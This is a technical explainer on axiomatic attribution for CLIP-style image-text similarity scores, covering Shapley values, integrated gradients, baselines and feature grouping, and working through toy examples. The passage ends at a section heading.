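# Axioms and guarantees for explaining image-text similarity in CLIP-style models

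## How an image-text score is computed, and what it means to attribute it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network from OpenAI that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. People use these scores to search photo collections by typed description and to sort images under a list of label names. CLIP-style image networks also process images for language models that answer questions about pictures. When a photograph of a dog chasing a ball scores high against "a dog with a ball", nobody can tell from the score whether the dog, the ball, the lawn behind them or just the word "dog" accounts for it. Attribution methods divide the score among regions of the image and words of the caption. Because a score can be divided in endless ways, many of which produce plausible heatmaps, some researchers want methods with proven guarantees.

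### From pixels and words to a score

CLIP is a dual encoder, with one network for images and one for text, which interact only at the last step, when the model compares their output vectors. The image network can be a Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The Vision Transformer cuts an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels, which makes HW/P² patches. A 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196, and each of these patches has 768 colour values (16 × 16 × 3). A learned linear map turns a patch's values into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. Attention layers then mix the sequence, so that every vector comes to depend on all the others, and the final state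 of the class token represents the whole image.

The text side works in much the same way. In the original model, described by Radford, Kim and colleagues in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), a tokenizer splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 49,152, then adds a start marker and an end marker. Each token in this Transformer can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The end marker comes last, so it can draw on the whole caption, and its final state represents the text.

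Two learned linear projections then carry the image representation and the text representation into a shared space. The results are the embeddings, g(I) for the image and h(T) for the text. The model divides each embedding by its length and takes the dot product, which makes the similarity score a cosine between −1 and 1:

$$s(I,T)=\frac{g(I)\cdot h(T)}{\lVert g(I)\rVert\,\lVert h(T)\rVert}$$

Because the encoders work separately, a search engine can embed a million images in advance and compare each new query with all of them using little computation. The separation also means that the image and text interact only in the dot product, where every term multiplies an image quantity by a text quantity. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, conclude that the predictions depend on interactions between features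 of the two inputs, so they attribute the score to pairs of patches and words.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP contrastively on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step embeds a batch of N pairs (32,768 in their runs) and fills an N-by-N table with the cosine between every image and every text, multiplied by a learned scale. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Each row is a multiple-choice question (which of these N texts belongs to this image?), and each column is the reverse question. Training minimises the average cross-entropy loss over both sets of questions, which pushes the N diagonal cosines up and the other N² − N down.

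SigLIP is the best-known variant. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with N² separate yes-or-no questions, one for each pairing. The loss for image i and text j is

$$-\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j+b)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, **x** and **y** are the embeddings after division by their lengths, and z is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise. The scale t and the bias b are learned. Nearly all pairings in a batch are mismatches, so training starts with b = −10, which makes the model predict a mismatch for almost every pair at first. (The displayed formula in the paper gives b the opposite sign, but its pseudocode and *BiCLIP* (2026) both add b, and only adding it fits the starting value.) Zhai and colleagues found the sigmoid loss clearly better than CLIP's with batches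 below about 16,000 pairs, but the difference disappeared with larger batches. The choice of loss matters little for attribution, because both losses train a score that is a cosine, up to a scale and a constant. Specialised models also keep this design. For example, *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) describes a medical model with the same two encoders and cosine.

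### A toy model

CLIP's encoders have tens of millions of parameters or more, so it helps to have a model whose attributions anyone can check by hand. Take an image with two patches, one showing a dog and one a ball, and a caption with two words, "dog" and "ball". The variables x₁ (dog patch), x₂ (ball patch), y₁ ("dog") and y₂ ("ball") equal 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The image encoder outputs (1 + 2x₁, 2x₂), the text encoder outputs (y₁, 1 + y₂), and the score is the plain dot product:

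$$s=(1+2x_1)\,y_1+2x_2\,(1+y_2)=y_1+2x_2+2x_1y_1+2x_2y_2$$

The score is (3, 2)·(1, 2) = 7 when all patches and words are present, and (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0 when all are absent. The two constant 1s imitate real encoders, which output a nonzero vector even for a black image or an empty caption. Because of these constants, the ball patch adds 2 to the score when both words are missing, and the word "dog" adds 1 when no patch is visible. All sixteen combinations of present and absent patches and words fit in a small table.

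| Visible patches | no words | "dog" | "ball" | both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ball | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| both | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

This table is a masking game, a function v that gives the similarity score for every subset of patches and words left visible. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) defines the same function for real models, where each hidden patch or token takes its value from a baseline, an input that represents absence. For one of the paper's examples, a CLIP model with 196 patches and 30 text tokens, the table would have 2²²⁶ entries, or about 10⁶⁸.

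The toy model leaves out the division by length, which can change whether a patch helps or hurts the score. Under the cosine, the full pair scores 7/√65, about 0.87. Hiding the dog patch lowers the dot product from 7 to 5 but raises the cosine to exactly 1, because the image vector becomes (1, 2), which points the same way as the text vector.

### Attributions, and why one might want theorems about them

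*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the usual definition of attribution. Given a function F, an input x with n features and a baseline x′, an attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th is the contribution of feature i to F(x). The paper suggests a black image as the baseline for vision models and all-zero word vectors for text, and the choice of baseline can change the attribution a great deal. Taken literally, the definition allows any list of n numbers, so further conditions are needed to separate good attributions from bad ones.

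Benchmarks are one way to evaluate an attribution method. A researcher can hide the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the score drops, or measure how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a human has drawn around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised both tests. An image with hidden pixels is unlike the training data, so the score may drop simply because the input is unusual. The box test penalises a method for correctly showing that the model relied on context, such as the leaf under a butterfly. They could not think of an empirical test that separated errors caused by altering the data from errors in the model or in the attribution method.

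An axiom is a requirement on the attribution method alone. It specifies a property that every attribution the method produces must have, for every model in some class, and one can prove whether the method meets it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give this as a reason to compare methods by their axioms, since a theorem about a method stays true on every benchmark. Occasionally, exactly one method satisfies all the axioms in a set. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes such a set as characterising the method. People can then debate the choice of axioms, which they can state and dispute one at a time, instead of debating heatmaps.

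### The classical axioms

*Completeness*, which game theorists call efficiency, requires that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the output minus the output at the baseline. Attributions can then be read in units of the score, so an attribution of 3 means three points. Leave-one-out, probably the most obvious method, violates completeness. Hiding each feature of the toy model in turn lowers the score by 2, 4, 3 and 2. These drops sum to 11 instead of the required 7 because leave-one-out counts each joint effect of a patch and a word twice.

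The *dummy axiom* requires zero attribution for any feature that never changes the output. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. A popular method that fills in missing features from their correlations in the training data violated the axiom by giving the seven unused features nonzero attributions.

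*Symmetry* requires two features to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method that switches features on in a fixed order and credits each with the change it causes can violate this. For the function x₁x₂x₃, with every feature at 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, the order 1, 2, 3 gives all the credit to the third feature and none to the other two.

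Under *linearity*, the attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble whose members vote. For CLIP-style models, linearity means that multiplying the cosine by the learned scale t multiplies every attribution by t. SigLIP's constant b adds nothing to any attribution under the dummy axiom, because no feature changes it. Rescaling each heatmap so that its brightest patch equals 1 violates linearity, because doubling the model's output then leaves the heatmap unchanged.

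*Sensitivity* requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. Raw gradients violate this axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, the function rises from 0 to 1, but it goes flat at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Completeness implies sensitivity for any method that gives zero to features whose value equals the baseline. This axiom is often called "sensitivity(a)", and the dummy axiom is also called "sensitivity(b)".

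*Implementation invariance* requires equal attributions for two models that compute the same function, even if their layers are arranged differently. Deep SHAP, which divides credit layer by layer, violates this axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, the attributions to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Methods that use only the masking game satisfy the axiom because they don't depend on the network's internal structure.

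### The Shapley value

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a coalition should share what they earn together. In the present setting the players are patches and words, and the earnings are the similarity score. For a masking game v on a set N of n features, feature i receives

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

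The bracket is the marginal contribution of i, which is how much the score changes when i is added to the features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of all n features. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average change in the score when i is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time.

The toy model's values follow from the table. In the order dog patch, ball patch, "dog", "ball", the score runs 0, 0, 2, 5, 7, so the four features contribute 0, 2, 3 and 2. In the reverse order it runs 0, 0, 1, 5, 7: the word "ball" contributes 0, "dog" 1, the ball patch 4 and the dog patch 2. Averaging the two orders gives

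- dog patch: 1
- ball patch: 3
- "dog": 2
- "ball": 1

These sum to 7, as completeness requires. Averaging over all 24 orders gives the same values. One order and its reverse are enough here because no term of the score involves more than two features, and each joint term goes to one of its two features in the first order and to the other in the second.

Shapley values can be computed faster from the expanded formula, y₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂. Its coefficients are the game's dividends. A dividend is the part of the value that a set of features produces jointly and no smaller set produces. In *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2022) recall the game theorist John Harsanyi's result that the Shapley value splits every dividend evenly among the members of its set. The ball patch gets its own 2 plus half of the 2 it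 shares with the word "ball", for a total of 3. Two of those points have nothing to do with the caption, but this can't be seen from the total. Attributing the score to pairs is a way to keep that information.

The Shapley value is the only attribution rule that satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity on every game. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short proof using unanimity games, which have value 1 when every member of some set T is present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, the features outside T are dummies and receive zero. Those inside T are interchangeable, so they receive equal shares by symmetry, and each share is 1/|T| by completeness. Every game that assigns 0 to the empty set is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, with the dividends as weights. Linearity then determines the attribution for all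 games.

All four axioms are needed to single out the Shapley value. Crediting features in one fixed order violates only symmetry, and doubling the Shapley value violates only completeness. Giving every feature an equal share, 7/4 each in the toy model, violates only the dummy axiom. Giving equal shares only to features that are not dummies violates only linearity.

Other lists of axioms also determine the Shapley value. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original list as three axioms, because his efficiency axiom also covers dummy players. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces linearity and the dummy axiom with strong monotonicity, which says that if a player's marginal contributions in one game are all at least as large as in another, the player's share must be at least as large too. Strong monotonicity, symmetry and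 completeness together are enough to determine the Shapley value.

Symmetry is needed to single out the Shapley value, even alongside local accuracy (another name for completeness), missingness (absent features get zero) and consistency (essentially Young's monotonicity). When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought the Shapley value into mainstream machine learning in 2017, under the name SHAP, they argued that these three conditions made symmetry redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi showed that they don't. The fixed-order rule meets all three and still gives all the credit for x₁x₂x₃ to the last feature. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves a correct version that adds a symmetry condition. Sarpong and Commey still repeat the faulty version in their 2026 survey.

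All these theorems apply to a game v that has already been chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that there are several ways to turn a model into a game, and that these yield very different Shapley values even though the same uniqueness theorem applies to each.

### Integrated gradients

Exact Shapley values need every entry of the masking game, which for 226 features is out of the question, so in practice one samples orders at random. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative for models with gradients. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and add up the gradients along the way:

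$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. By the chain rule, the n integrands, each multiplied by its factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), add up to the rate at which F changes along the line, and the integral of that rate is F(x) − F(x′). This also solves the problem with flat regions, because the path crosses the stretch where the function was still rising. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the attributions' sum within 5% of F(x) − F(x′).

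In the toy model, all four variables move from 0 to 1 together, so each equals α along the path. The gradient for the dog patch is 2y₁ = 2α, which integrates to 1. The gradient for the ball patch is 2 + 2α, which integrates to 3, and the two words get 2 and 1. These are again the Shapley values, because along this path each feature in a product of k features gets the integral of αᵏ⁻¹. That integral is 1/k, the same share that the Shapley value assigns.

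Integrated gradients and the Shapley value no longer agree once the function is not a sum of such products. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients credit x₁ with the whole change of 1, because x₁ sets the minimum. The Shapley value credits each variable with 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Real encoders are not sums of such products, because they include attention layers and division by length, so the two methods will generally differ on CLIP.

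The uniqueness claim for integrated gradients is also narrower than Shapley's. Integrating the gradient along any monotonic path from baseline to input satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that use a single path, only the straight line preserves symmetry. But averages over several paths can also satisfy all these axioms. The Shapley value, for example, is the average over the n! paths that switch on one feature at a time. When features can vary continuously, infinitely many methods therefore satisfy the four axioms behind Shapley's theorem.

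Sundararajan and Najmi use further axioms to distinguish the Shapley value with a fixed baseline from integrated gradients. Under both methods, attributions don't depend on the units in which features are measured. Adding demand monotonicity to this property selects the Shapley value. This axiom requires that if the output never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature cannot lower its attribution. Adding proportionality instead selects integrated gradients. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. In their example, (x₁ + x₂)³ equals 216 at (5, 1). Integrated gradients attribute 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, a ratio of five to one, while the Shapley value attributes 170 and 46.

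## What is being explained, and what counts as absent

The classical axioms require a function that outputs a single number and a baseline that represents absence. A dual encoder outputs a vector for each input and a score for each image-text pair, and none of its inputs inherently represents absence. Someone must therefore choose what to explain and how to represent absence before any theorem can apply, and these choices can reverse the ranking of the image patches.

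### One image, four targets

Only the target changes in the table. Throughout, the toy image shows the dog and the ball, the baseline hides both, and the attributions are Shapley values.

| Target | Dog patch | Ball patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both caption words | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Score with "dog" minus score with "ball" | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Dot product with the full image's own embedding | 6 | 4 | 10 |
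| Cosine with the full image's own embedding | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

All four rows satisfy completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity. These axioms can't determine which row is the right explanation, because the rows are answers to different questions. The first row differs from the earlier values of 1 and 3 because the caption is now fixed, so the patches no longer share credit with the words.

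### Explaining an embedding

The last two rows explain the image's embedding without any caption. Attributing a single coordinate of the embedding would be simpler but arbitrary, because the coordinates of a CLIP embedding have no fixed meaning. Rotating all image and text embeddings in the same way leaves every cosine and the training loss unchanged, but the new coordinates would produce different heatmaps.

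Even coordinates that are meant to have a meaning make poor targets for explanation. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, tested this on autoencoders whose training encourages each coordinate to track one property of the image, such as a shape's position or size. They trained 120 on handwritten digits and 120 on simple shapes, then examined the network in each group whose coordinates had the least similar heatmaps. These heatmaps were still hard to interpret. For example, one coordinate responded to the interior of a square in one image and only to its edges in a similar image. Stronger pressure to separate the properties didn't reliably separate the heatmaps either. As the pressure increased, the heatmaps became slightly less alike on the digits (a rank correlation of −0.15 between pressure and similarity) and more alike on the shapes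 (0.43). This makes sense because a network can compute both the position and the size of a shape from its edges.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's alternative uses all the coordinates at once. Attribute each coordinate separately, multiply each result by the coordinate's value for the image, and add everything up. If the attribution method is linear, a single run on a single function gives the same answer. For an image I, that function is

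$$q(J)=g(I)\cdot g(J)$$

where J is any altered version of I, such as a masked one. The target is thus the similarity between the altered image and the original. The paper calls the result label-free feature importance, because it needs no class label or caption.

Completeness carries over in one step. A complete method applied to q gives attributions that sum to q(I) − q(I′), where I′ is the baseline image. Since q(I) is the dot product of g(I) with itself,

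$$\sum_i \phi_i=\lVert g(I)\rVert^2-g(I)\cdot g(I')$$

The total to divide among the patches is the squared length of the image embedding minus a constant that depends on the baseline. Methods that average over many baselines subtract the average of that constant instead. In the toy model, the full image has the embedding (3, 2), with squared length 13, and the blank image has the embedding (1, 0). Their dot product is 3, so the total is 13 − 3 = 10 points.

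With unit-length embeddings, which CLIP uses for its scores, the first term is always 1 and the second is a cosine:

$$\sum_i \phi_i=1-\cos\big(g(I),g(I')\big)$$

This is also half the squared distance between the two unit vectors. The total divided among the patches therefore measures how far the photograph's embedding lies from the baseline's. If the encoder places a photograph and a grey rectangle close together, this total is small, however well the photograph matches its caption.

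Dividing by length also reverses the order of the two patches in the table. When the ball is hidden, adding the dog patch changes the image vector from (1, 0) to (3, 0). This triples the vector's length without changing its direction, so the dog patch gets credit under the dot product but none under the cosine. Label-free importance uses the dot product, while a similar method called RELAX uses the cosine (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*).

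Label-free importance avoids the problem of arbitrary coordinates. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that it doesn't change under any orthogonal transformation of the embedding space, which includes rotations, reflections and reorderings of the coordinates. The proof is short. These transformations preserve dot products, so q remains the same function, and the same function receives the same attributions. (The last step needs implementation invariance, so it can fail for methods that pass credit back layer by layer.)

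The guarantee doesn't extend to stretching. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every image embedding in the toy model and halve the first coordinate of every text embedding. All image-text scores stay the same, but the label-free attributions of the dog and ball patches go from 6 and 4 to 24 and 4. So for a model that scores with a plain dot product, label-free importance can depend on something that has no effect on any image-text score. This particular example doesn't work with cosine similarity, because stretching changes those scores too.

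A target without a caption is useful for comparing encoders. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained four encoders on the same handwritten digits, three to restore or reproduce images and one to classify digits. The correlations between the encoders' heatmaps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, so encoders trained for different tasks relied on rather different pixels. But explaining why a photograph matches "a dog with a ball" requires a target that includes the caption.

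### Similarity to one thing rather than another

Lin and colleagues object that label-free importance rewards a feature for moving the embedding towards the image's own embedding from any direction at all, including directions that mean nothing to a person. They replace the image's own embedding with two sets of examples. The *corpus* contains examples of what the user is asking about, and the *foil* contains what the user wants to compare it with. The target is the average cosine with the corpus minus the average cosine with the foil. For CLIP, both sets can consist of captions:

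$$\gamma(I)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{T\in C}s(I,T)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{T\in F}s(I,T)$$

Every term contains the same image embedding, so γ(I) is the dot product of the image's unit vector and a fixed vector, the mean corpus embedding minus the mean foil embedding. A patch gets a high attribution if it turns the image's embedding in that direction. By completeness, the attributions sum to γ(I) − γ(I′), the contrast for the image minus the contrast for the baseline.

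The foil can also be a random sample, for example of images from the training set. Lin and colleagues prove how large the sample must be for the estimated contrast to be accurate. About 4,240 examples are enough to keep the error below 0.05 with 99% probability for any encoder, and about 1,060 are enough if the embeddings have no negative coordinates. A foil of hand-picked captions needs no such estimate.

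The experiments show why the corpus matters. One used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Starting from a blurred copy of each image, Lin and colleagues restored the pixels with the highest attributions first and tracked the probability that a simple classifier on top of the encoder gave to the corpus class. When the image belonged to that class, the average probability was 0.663 with corpus and foil and 0.630 with the label-free target. When the image belonged to another class, it was 0.107 with corpus and foil, 0.039 with the label-free target, and 0.070 when pixels were restored in random order. Label-free heatmaps were thus worse than chance at showing which pixels of, say, a dog image look like a cat, which they are not designed to show.

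For CLIP itself, Lin and colleagues give example heatmaps but no measurements. They compared captions such as "This is a photo of a P" with the same sentence about something else, and the heatmaps highlighted a bee rather than a flower and a mountain rather than the clouds around it. They also note that the method can't explain similarity to a corpus the model has learned nothing about.

### Differences between scores, and probabilities

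The preference for caption A over caption B is s(I, A) − s(I, B), a weighted sum of two scores with weights 1 and −1. Any linear method therefore attributes the preference by subtracting B's heatmap from A's, as long as both use the same baseline and neither has been rescaled for display. In the toy model, the dog and ball patches get 2 and 2 for the caption "dog" and 0 and 4 for the caption "ball", so subtracting gives 2 for the dog patch and −2 for the ball patch.

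These two numbers sum to zero, yet the model prefers "dog" by 5 to 4. It prefers "dog" by the same margin, 1 to 0, when the image is blank, so the preference comes from the caption and the baseline. Someone who saw only the heatmap, with one patch for "dog" and one against, could easily conclude that the model had no preference.

But people often use CLIP as a classifier, where softmax turns the scores of several captions into probabilities that sum to 1. With two captions, the probability of A is σ(t(s(I, A) − s(I, B))), where σ is the logistic function and t is the learned scale. This probability isn't a weighted sum of the scores, so linearity doesn't apply.

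In fact, the attributions of the scores don't determine the attributions of the probability at all. Take two models with t = 1 and the following preferences for A over B:

- first model: x₁ + 3x₂
- second model: 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂

The Shapley values of the preference are 1 and 3 in both models. Both models assign A a probability of 0.5 for the blank image and 0.982 for the full one. But the Shapley values of the probability are 0.13 and 0.35 in the first model and 0.05 and 0.43 in the second. The logistic function flattens out at high values, so these values depend on how the preference changes between the blank image and the full one.

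Flattening is severe in practice because t is about 100 in CLIP. If hiding a patch halves the gap between two cosines from 0.10 to 0.05, the probability drops only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Adding a third caption to the list also changes the probabilities, and therefore their attributions, but not the first two captions' scores. A complete method will still divide a probability exactly, but this takes a separate run. The log-odds between two captions are easier to handle because they equal t times the difference in scores, so by linearity their attributions follow from those of the scores.

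### What stands for absence

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to give the hidden features a value: use a fixed reference such as a black image, average over many references drawn independently of the visible features, or average over values that are plausible given the visible features. The two averages agree only if the features are independent, and neighbouring patches of a photograph are not. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions.

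How absent parts of an image are represented affects the heatmap. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients give zero to the pixels of a perfectly black dog, because those pixels equal the baseline. Lin and colleagues use a blurred copy of the image instead. Blurring removes edges and texture but keeps the broad colours, so a blue sky still looks like a sky and gets little credit for being blue. Baniecki and colleagues set hidden patches to zero after the usual colour normalisation, which subtracts an average colour, so a hidden patch is flat grey rather than black.

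For text, Baniecki and colleagues hide a token by switching off attention to it, so that other tokens can't use it. They always keep the start marker, end marker and padding, and never attribute anything to them. They also list deleting the word, or replacing it with a token for an unknown or masked word, as alternatives. Deleting a word shifts all later words one position earlier, which switching off attention doesn't do.

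An explanation can also represent absence by filling the hidden parts of an image with another photograph. Hamilton and colleagues asked why an image-to-image search engine chose a picture of a guitar player as the best match for another picture of a guitar player. With no background image, the explanation highlighted the guitar. When they used the second-best result, a picture of a guitar, as the background, the explanation highlighted the player. Both results contained a guitar, so the guitar couldn't explain why the first ranked higher.

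For one simple kind of model, Hamilton and colleagues derive a formula for this. The model averages an image's features over all HW locations of a grid and scores two images by the dot product of their averages. The Shapley value of location (h, w) in the result y, for a query x and a background b, is

$$\phi_{hw}=\frac{1}{HW}\,\bar{x}\cdot(y_{hw}-b_{hw})$$

where x̄ is the query's average feature vector. Adding this up over all locations gives the score of y minus the score of b. If b is the runner-up, the heatmap therefore divides exactly the margin by which the best result won. The formula no longer gives Shapley values when the model uses a cosine, and Hamilton and colleagues then estimate them by sampling masks.

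A CLIP-style model still computes a similarity score when the image is blank and the caption is empty. The Vision Transformer adds a position vector to every patch, including blank ones, and includes the class token as usual. On the text side, the start and end markers remain even when every word is hidden. The model then scales both outputs to length 1, however small they were, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero only if they are perpendicular. Baniecki and colleagues found that this score stays about the same for captions of different lengths, so it is a stable reference point, but it causes errors in pairwise methods that assume it is zero.

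### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

CLIP was trained on whole photographs and their captions, so its training did not prepare it for a photograph half covered by grey squares or a caption with its nouns missing. According to Baniecki and colleagues, images become unrecognisable and captions ambiguous once enough tokens are hidden.

Shapley values depend heavily on inputs with few visible features. A feature is equally likely to appear at any position in a random order, so about a tenth of the marginal contributions come from inputs with less than a tenth of the features visible. With 226 features, those inputs show at most 22 patches and tokens.

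Masking can produce strange scores. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, hiding the faces of a smiling man and child, along with some of the caption's words, pushed the score below that of the empty input. Hiding redundant parts of an input can also raise the score above that of the original input. The model may be responding sensibly to a mismatch between the remaining image and text, or it may be responding to the grey squares. The masking game contains only the scores, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

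Attributions that satisfy the axioms still depend on how the model scores partly masked inputs. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the score of the full input minus that of the empty one, but the scores of partly masked inputs determine how that total is split. In the first row of the table, the image scores 7 in full, 1 when blank, 3 with only the dog visible and 5 with only the ball visible. Suppose a second model gives the same scores, except that the ball-only image gets 3 instead of 5. The attributions for the dog and ball patches change from 2 and 4 to 3 and 3, although the two models agree on the full photograph. If the models also agree on every other natural photograph, ordinary use would not reveal the difference.

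One remedy is to weight masks by size, so that lightly masked inputs count for more. Another is to fill the gaps with plausible content, which keeps the inputs realistic. This requires a second model and can violate the dummy axiom, as in the earlier diabetes example. Plausible content also tends to restore what the mask was supposed to remove. For example, if a dog's head and tail are still visible, the most plausible way to fill the gap is with the rest of the dog.

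### Patches, tokens and phrases

The features are also a choice. Hamilton and colleagues list irregular regions of similar pixels, small square crops and locations in a network's internal grid as possible parts of an image. One common version of CLIP divides a 224-pixel image into 49 patches, and another divides it into 196. Tokenizers also differ, and Baniecki and colleagues had to drop "goldfish" and "ipod" from some tests because SigLIP's tokenizer splits each word into several tokens.

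The number of pieces an input is split into affects how credit is divided. Suppose the score rises by 1 only when a certain patch and a certain medical term are both fully visible. If the term is a single token, the Shapley value gives half a point to the patch and half to the term. If the tokenizer splits the term into four pieces, symmetry gives all five features equal shares, so the patch gets 0.2 and the term 0.8. The model's behaviour is the same and all the axioms hold in both cases, so the axioms can't determine what should count as one feature.

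*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, a study from July 2026, examines this problem in radiology, where the term "saddle embolus" (a blood clot at a fork in an artery) becomes "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". The study groups tokens and then hides or shows each group as a whole, which turns the original masking game into a smaller one. It compares four ways of grouping:

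- the raw tokens
- whole words
- noun phrases, with all remaining tokens left single
- "smart depth", which uses a grammar parser to merge words with their modifiers

The researchers fitted single and pairwise effects to the scores of masked inputs, using captions from ROCOv2, a collection of radiology images. On 128 short captions, noun phrases and smart depth best predicted the ranking of masked inputs, with median rank correlations close to 0.9. Their median adjusted R², the share of variation in the scores that the fit accounts for, minus a penalty for each extra variable, was above 0.7. The researchers also compared how far the score moved when they kept or removed the highest-ranked features in the explanation. On this measure, smart depth scored 0.79 and raw tokens 0.73, a small gap relative to the standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.34.

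The results for captions of more than 30 words are less clear. Using raw tokens meant fitting over 70 variables from 50,000 masked inputs, while smart depth reduced the input to fewer than 15 concepts. Grouping gave a much higher adjusted R², which was negative for two captions when raw tokens were used. Plain R² was similar across the groupings, however, so much of the advantage comes from the penalty on extra variables. Raw tokens also scored slightly better when features were kept or removed. The researchers suggest that raw tokens pick up the model's scattered attention to adverbs and background noise, which grouping deliberately smooths out. But if the model relies on those words, a faithful explanation should show that.

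Grouping made individual explanations easier to read. For "CT angiogram with saddle embolus", the raw explanation spread credit over the fragments and gave much of it to "angiogram", while smart depth concentrated it on the clot. In another caption, the explanation based on single words didn't distinguish the right kidney from the left, and grouping "the right kidney" into one phrase fixed this. But the quality of the groups depends on the parser. In a caption about a nodule in one breast, the parser put "breast" and "nodule" into separate groups, so the explanation didn't treat the finding and its location as one concept.

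## Completeness when only one input is attributed

The classical theorems apply to a dual encoder as soon as someone holds the caption fixed. The text embedding becomes a constant vector, and the score becomes an ordinary function of the image. In the toy model, the caption with both words has the embedding (1, 2), so the score is

$$s=(1+2x_1)\cdot 1+2x_2\cdot 2=1+2x_1+4x_2$$

As before, the patches get 2 and 4, which sum to the full score of 7 minus the blank image's score of 1. Integrated gradients give the same values as Shapley here because no term contains both patches. Similarly, with the image held fixed, the word "dog" gets 3 and "ball" gets 2, which sum to 7 minus the image's score of 2 with an empty caption.

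Integrated gradients needs only a differentiable function and a baseline, so it can be applied to a dual encoder by fixing the caption and treating the similarity as a function of the image alone. *From What to How* (2025) uses it with ten steps to divide the cosine between an image and a fixed class label among internal components of CLIP. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) nevertheless describes the method as "not applicable to dual encoders", because the similarity comes from interactions between two inputs. This makes more sense as an objection to what can be concluded from the resulting attributions.

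### Two models with the same heatmaps

The 2 and the 4 don't reveal which word each patch matched. Consider a second model with three-dimensional embeddings, (1, x₁, x₂) for the image and (y₁, 2y₂, 2 + 2y₁) for the text. Its score is

$$s=y_1+2x_2+2x_1y_2+2x_2y_1$$

In this model, the dog patch interacts with the word "ball", and the ball patch with the word "dog". The score is still 1 + 2x₁ + 4x₂ with both words present and 2 + 3y₁ + 2y₂ with both patches present, as in the original model. Every method that satisfies implementation invariance therefore produces the same image heatmap and the same text heatmap for both models, even though only the original matches each patch to the correct word.

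Adding the two heatmaps doesn't help, because the sum counts each joint effect of a patch and a word twice, as leave-one-out does. Changing the caption to "dog" alone does reveal a difference between the models, because the patches then get 2 and 2 in the original model but 0 and 4 in the second.

### The cosine ignores length

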